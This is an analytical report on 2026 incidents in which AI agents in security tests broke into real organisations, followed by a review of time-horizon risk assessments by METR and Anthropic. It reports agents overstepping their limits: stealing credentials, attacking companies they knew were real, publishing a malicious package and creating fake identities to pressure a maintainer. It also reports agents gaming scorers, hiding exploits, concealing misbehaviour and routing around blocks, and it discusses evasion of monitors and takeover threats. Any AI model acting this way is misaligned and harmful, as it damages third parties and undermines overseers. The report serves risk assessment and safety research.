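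The damage was modest for such deep access. The agents copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for many internal services. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Schneier (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company rebuilt the affected machines, which made up about a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News (*OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*).

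Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The modest damage therefore reflects the agents' goals and is a poor guide to what an agent trying to destroy data could have done with the same access.

### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR used an AI model to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, all of which had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped, but it thinks an outside process probably killed them, because they hadn't discussed running out of budget together. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It closed the flaws they had used, removed the agents from its machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

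Losing the coordinators slowed the attack but did not end it. Traffic on the message board fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, about 23 hours after the mass exit. The agents had already shared many of the stolen credentials, so the remaining agents could presumably continue without direction.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The company detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, but didn't know whose agents they were.

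OpenAI took a week longer to find out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the companies realised they had both been tracking the same stolen credentials. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including security keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems.

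### Many agents and no single long plan

Some agents used the message board to take over work that others had started. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, which the new agent used to avoid repeating work. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to this agent.

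The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, pausing it or objecting to it. In one case, an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup. Other agents with little budget left risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time, though it says this is hard to confirm without more experiments.

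This is better evidence than the separate tests of replication skills that relays of agents can work, but the agents coordinated unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none of them answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work. According to METR, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

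The attack grew out of one of several projects for fooling the scorer, and nobody had planned it from the start. The newcomer that had assigned much of the work seemed to lose interest when it found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. The agents also didn't have to support themselves, which they would have to do in rogue replication. They hijacked one outside machine as a base, but OpenAI paid for nearly all of their computing.

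### Whether the agents adapted to countermeasures

OpenAI had already tried to stop agents from misusing the software server. Agents had been leaving each other notes there since 12 May, and in early July they made so many requests that the server failed. OpenAI blocked the method they had used to gain administrator access and switched to a clean replacement on 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. By 8 July, agents were using a different method to exchange messages on the replacement.

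The new agents probably weren't reacting to a countermeasure, though their behavior looks like adaptation to one. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased the old messages, and the founder of the main board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. OpenAI's explanation is that agents could use the old board during part of the research model's training, and that training had rewarded improvised communication. If so, the model had learned a habit that survived the fix, and new agents could act on it without remembering anything. OpenAI could stop this by shutting down the model, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of it.

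When Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, several of them looked for ways around the block, and the hijacked outside machine gave them another route.

The agents reacted much more mildly to the final lockout. METR quotes one agent that decided to wait, another that mistook the lockout for an overloaded server, and a third that told the others its credential no longer worked. OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened the same day. This is some evidence that the agents were poor at recovering from a determined defence, but most of them had already stopped, and METR's study did not cover events after 13 July.

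A later episode is more worrying because it shows that a campaign can resume after a gap if its tools survive, even if the agents that made them are gone. On 19 July, agents from a separate test run, using a different unreleased model, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's software server and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders therefore have to remove what the agents leave behind as well as shut them down. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages.

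### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left them connected.

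Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually identified the company as real but carried on.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email provider required a phone number. It tried to find a free number, then tried to get money to pay for one, then switched to an email provider that didn't block it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package.

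In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

The search for an email provider is a good example of persistence through setbacks, but nobody was trying to stop the model. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they had taken no countermeasures for the models to adapt to.

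### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI had its own incident days later, during a routine test. Its *Incident Report* discloses that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do with it.

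The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that they also created fake online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. AISI later saw similar conduct from GPT-6 Astra in simulations, but the person in this incident was real. This was the closest the agents came in these incidents to working against a human who could refuse, and it failed. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports no known harm.

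AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour. AISI then ended the tests. The activity was spread over several runs, so its dates don't show that any one agent kept going for three days.

### Action time and discovery time

| Incident | How long the agents acted | Delay before discovery | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
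| Hugging Face | About two and a half days inside its systems | Two to three days for Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week after the lockout | Four code repositories copied, five customer datasets accessed, credentials stolen, machines rebuilt | Most agents stopped for an unknown reason; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic, three organisations | About an hour for the malicious package; not published for the rest | About three months for the earliest | Credentials stolen, live data accessed, malicious code run on 15 systems | One model stopped itself; PyPI removed the package |
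| AISI | Within 25–28 July, over several runs | Three days at most | None known | AISI ended the tests |

Late discovery can make an agent appear more persistent than it was. Anthropic found its earliest incidents about three months after they happened, but nothing suggests that a model spent those months hiding or defending its access. The delay reflects how closely people were watching, but it still matters for the victims because stolen credentials can be used until someone changes them.

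OpenAI's agents misused the software server for over two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents didn't need much skill at evasion, because people who saw them let them carry on. Such a low risk of being stopped after a mistake would greatly help a long campaign, but a security test may be unusually forgiving because staff expect strange behaviour.

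### How representative these incidents are

These few cases come from tests in which agents had instructions to break into something and some of the usual safeguards were switched off. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its released products can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but much less so about a criminal who has the model without those safeguards.

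We also can't estimate from these incidents how often agents behave like this. AISI found unsanctioned action in about 8% of its runs, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. Anthropic found it in 0.004% of the runs it reviewed, but it counted only successful break-ins and covered a much larger collection of tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. All of these counts omit agents that nobody noticed, which may be the ones that were best at hiding.

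Even the best-documented case has gaps. METR had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

None of the incidents came close to causing national-scale damage, and the agents never tried to keep control of anything beyond what would help them pass a test. At Hugging Face, most of the agents had stopped before the company locked out the rest, so even there the defenders never had to lock out the whole group.

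## Safety assessments that rely on time horizons

Evaluators and AI companies have published several assessments that use the length of task a model can complete as evidence of how dangerous it is. The clearest example is METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR set out the steps of its reasoning, put numbers on most of them and limited its conclusion to a period that has since ended, so we can check how accurate the assessment was.

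### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI might, within six months, develop AI capable of contributing to a takeover. It could not test for a takeover directly, so it looked for two precursor abilities, speeding up AI research tenfold and replicating rogue. It reasoned that if AI systems can do neither, the risk of a takeover is probably low.

The measured 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project this forward, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25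 minutes for April 2026.

METR believed that most other projection methods would also give a horizon below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its ceiling. It then asked whether a model with that horizon could bring about either precursor.

METR doubted that the AI could make research ten times faster, because people would need to check its code. If reviewing code takes a fraction *r* of the time people would have needed to write it themselves, the AI can't speed up that work by more than a factor of 1/*r*. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the writing time, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require researchers to stop checking most of the work, and a model that fails half of its 20-hour tasks is too unreliable for that.

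METR's assessment of rogue replication relied on its judgement that evading investigators would take far more reliability than OpenAI's agents would have. METR concluded that the takeover risk from these agents over the next six months was "very low" if progress stayed on trend.

The argument about rogue replication is the weaker of the two because it includes no estimate of the task's length. A 20-hour horizon could be half of what the task requires or a hundredth. METR's staff did not measure this gap, though their judgement deserves weight because they have watched a great many agents fail.

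METR also looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to about 3 hours 30 minutes. When METR also counted the model's cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of the interval was 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning. But 17.4 hours is close to the ceiling, even before adding the growth expected over the next six months.

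The assessment also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would directly push it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the model did no security-critical work without some human oversight. METR examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR found none, but thought a model like this could easily tell that it was being tested.

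### What METR left out

METR did not assess misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use, or the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also left out most sabotage of AI developers' work because it found it hard to decide which kinds to include.

METR never offered reassurance about one-off large damage in general. A criminal's use of the model to attack a payment network would count as misuse. An agent that attacked the network on its own initiative would need neither precursor, because it wouldn't have to speed up AI research or pay for its own servers.

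A horizon just under 20 hours would also not be a good reason to dismiss such an attack. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, is a 20-hour task, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since completed it. The level of ability that METR considered too low for rogue replication was therefore about enough for one intrusion into an undefended network.

### How the projection compares with later readings

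METR based its projection on the growth of OpenAI's models and applied it to OpenAI, so OpenAI's later models are the right test of it. The measurement closest to April 2026 is for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports preliminary METR results of 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes. A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that doubled every four to seven months would have reached about 4.5 to 7 hours by the end of April. The lower result is therefore close to the ordinary trend, and even the higher one is just inside METR's pessimistic projection.

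The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded those runs and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Sol appeared about two months after the date of the projection, but METR's 60-day allowance makes it relevant, because OpenAI could have had a similar model by late April. The projection held under METR's usual scoring but failed badly under the other two methods.

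METR reasonably counts cheating as failure, since a program that passes its tests only by cheating does not work. But some of the cheating required skills an attacker would want. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code. A score that counts these runs as failures may measure software engineering fairly but understate how well the model could break into a computer system.

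Time horizons measured on released models also can't show what unreleased models OpenAI had that spring, but METR's conclusion covered everything OpenAI developed. These measurements can miss models like the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

METR estimated that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which exceeds the 13 hours 25 minutes in its projection, and AISI was already publishing results for the model in April. Anyone who had treated the projection as an upper limit for the whole industry would therefore have been wrong before the six months were over. This doesn't refute the projection itself, which wasn't about Anthropic.

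No takeover attempt occurred during those months, but that is very weak evidence that METR was right that the risk was very low. Even if the risk had been one in ten, most likely nothing would have happened.

### What remains when the scale stops at 16 hours

These readings can no longer show that a leading model is below METR's 2025 ceiling of 20 hours, because the tasks behind them can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A result of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, but showing that a model is below the ceiling requires an upper bound. Horizons would also grow from 16 to 20 hours quickly, in less than six weeks if they double every four months and in about ten weeks if they double every seven months.

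METR argued that a model below the 20-hour ceiling could not bring about the precursors. That argument doesn't establish whether a model above the ceiling is dangerous, so evaluators would need other evidence. METR has since introduced longer tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues described the relevant capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks would also improve only the measurement of a model's time horizon, and the length of rogue replication, with which it is compared, would still be unknown.

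For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR compared models instead of relying on a time horizon. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. It therefore did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This reasoning works only if existing models are well below a dangerous level, because a series of small improvements could still cross it.

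METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model with a cleaner record, since that model could have learned to evade monitoring, and a test before release cannot show whether it has.

METR published this on 26 June, about a month after OpenAI staff saw agents misusing an internal software server and let them continue. OpenAI could detect misbehaviour, as METR said, but did not reliably act on it. An assessment that relies on people to catch a misbehaving agent should also examine what they do afterwards.

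### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a different kind of assessment. It covers agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR then judged whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop.

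When it assessed agents' means, METR found that they were strong at software work that is easy to check but weak at strategy and stealth. It based this finding partly on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

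To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Because an AI model does most of its difficult thinking in written reasoning that a monitor can read, METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring as the researcher did.

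METR believed that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This is much better evidence about sustained adaptive action than a 20-hour ceiling, because METR specified the opposition the agents would face. It does little to rule out one-off large damage. A rogue deployment isn't robust if its developer can shut it down within a week, but the hypothetical agent in the payment network needed far less time than that.

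The judgement also assumes that a company investigates. Once OpenAI investigated its agents in July, it began stopping them within hours, which fits METR's view that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown. But the attack on Hugging Face had begun more than a week earlier. The episode is also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI had started the runs itself and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to survive.

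Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same attack. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises lectures in which he argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He thinks a group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. By his account, the main things missing from the attack were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. These are a large part of what defines a takeover attempt, so the attack is better evidence about what agents can do together than about what they would try to do.

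METR acknowledged several limits of its report. A company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. The four companies in the report could redact non-public information, and METR flagged redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the report itself, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements.

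METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on METR's website, lists a second exercise for August to October of that year. In November METR published a study, based on extensive non-public data, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That study doesn't update the earlier judgement about rogue deployments at four companies, which describes the agents of February and March 2026.

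### The International AI Safety Report

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This is much shorter than METR's figures, mostly because it requires a higher success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes and a 50% horizon more than five times as long. A developer could quote the 80% horizon to make a model seem harmless, or the 50% horizon to help sell it.

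Bengio and colleagues also found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors during longer tasks. Since they expect a loss of control to require long autonomous operation, these limits imply that the systems they reviewed were well short of being able to cause one. They were much less reassuring about biological weapons. Several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Short time horizons do not rule this out either, because a novice can keep the project going and ask the model for one piece of help at a time.

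They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that deliberately does badly on tests would also appear to have a shorter time horizon than it really has.

### What Anthropic concludes about its models

Anthropic's own arguments have moved away from task length. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe by any of nine routes, including escaping and operating independently, running a persistent rogue deployment, and corrupting decisions in major governments. It based this argument on claims that the model was unreliable on complex work, especially work requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such work, and that it was unlikely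 to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic did not try to cover the risk that the model would help a novice make biological weapons.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR thought a very expensive setup, such as one that took a consensus of 1,000 attempts, might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably, but considered such a setup too costly and still too weak to make sabotage a serious risk. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which tasks were too complex for the model to carry out deceptively, perhaps by giving their length.

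By September 2026, models could do far more than tens of minutes of work, and the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains no claim based on a short time horizon. Anthropic judges each kind of harm separately. It treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, so it relies on safeguards to prevent such help. It does not treat the model as able to help make new ones, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic also saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, although the model matched or beat Anthropic's earlier models on every cyber test in the card.

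This offers only limited reassurance about one-off large damage. An attacker may not need a new weapon or a new kind of cyberattack, so the risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic had found no critical way around the cyber safeguards. But when it tested the model as an agent without the usual extra protections, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

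The judgements relevant to lasting disempowerment are about misalignment and automated research. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also said that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its judgement about research. METR did some of that testing over ten business days. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 and, on long tasks, weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided. But METR said its work was not meant to check whether the model stayed within any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

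METR's later work casts some doubt on the judgement about research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's accompanying study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

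METR and Anthropic could both be right. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, less than the doubling Anthropic was looking for. Even a true doubling would not meet METR's 2025 precursor, which was researchers working ten times faster. But in 2025 METR could dismiss that precursor because agents were so unreliable, and a year later it was measuring the acceleration.

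Outside reviewers also have different amounts of freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

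| Assessment | Outcome considered unlikely | Main reasons | Coverage of one-off large damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe | Unreliable on long tasks, poor at hiding, no stable dangerous goals | Help for novices with biological weapons left out |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Takeover by agents OpenAI develops within six months | Projected horizon below 20 hours | Misuse and weapons left out |
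| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | A rogue deployment that survives a determined shutdown | Weak strategy and stealth; monitors can read the agents' reasoning | Not its subject |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Not far ahead of existing models | Not its subject |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Catastrophe from misalignment; help with new chemical or biological weapons | Can't replace scarce experts | Relies on safeguards against help with known weapons |

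### What a horizon argument has to state

A horizon argument can still be useful, but it has to specify the outcome it rules out, and "catastrophe" is too broad. Engineers in industries such as aviation often present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case has to identify the harmful events it covers, and it is still unclear which events it should cover for the most advanced AI systems.

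The argument must also state the length of the required task and the source of that figure. An expert's estimate for a particular network attack is a reasonable basis. For lasting disempowerment, it may be better to identify a step that every route requires and estimate its length. Showing that a model can't do that step rules out disempowerment only if there is no way around it. METR's precursors were an attempt to identify such steps, but METR accepted that AI might contribute to a takeover without them, for instance through sabotage.

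The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has at most a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is at most *n* × *p*, even if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a developer expects no more than ten attempts and wants to keep the total risk below 1%. Each attempt must then have no more than a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the chance of failing is constant throughout the task, the task has to be about ten times as long as the model's horizon, which is 160 hours of human work for a model with a 16-hour horizon. On METR's logistic curve, with the slope measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the task has to be about 4,500 times as long as the horizon, or about 36 years of human work for the same model.

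OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. With 10,000 attempts and the same 1% limit, the task would have to be about 20 times as long as the horizon on the first curve and 20 million times as long on the second. Nobody knows which curve holds at such lengths. A developer therefore can't conclude from a horizon alone that an operation will fail if agents can try it thousands of times, and would have to test the operation itself or limit the attempts.

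The developer should also say how much human help the argument allows for, and count only the part of the task left to the agent. An argument that assumes no human help does not cover use by criminals, who would presumably help the agent as much as they could.

Finally, the argument needs an expiry date. If it holds only while the horizon is below a ceiling *C*, and horizons double every *D* months from a measured value *H*, it lasts for

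$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{H}\right)$$

months. For METR's assessment, with a 20-hour ceiling, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a doubling time of four months, this is about eleven and a half months. Starting from the top of METR's confidence interval, it is about seven, and allowing for a model already in internal use for 60 days cuts it to about five. METR's choice of six months was therefore reasonable, though not especially cautious. Its conclusion expired in May 2026 and can't support claims about later models.

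Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control with confidence, even over a period of months. She also complained that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. METR's projection was a partial exception because it gave a number and a date, which anyone could later compare with the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
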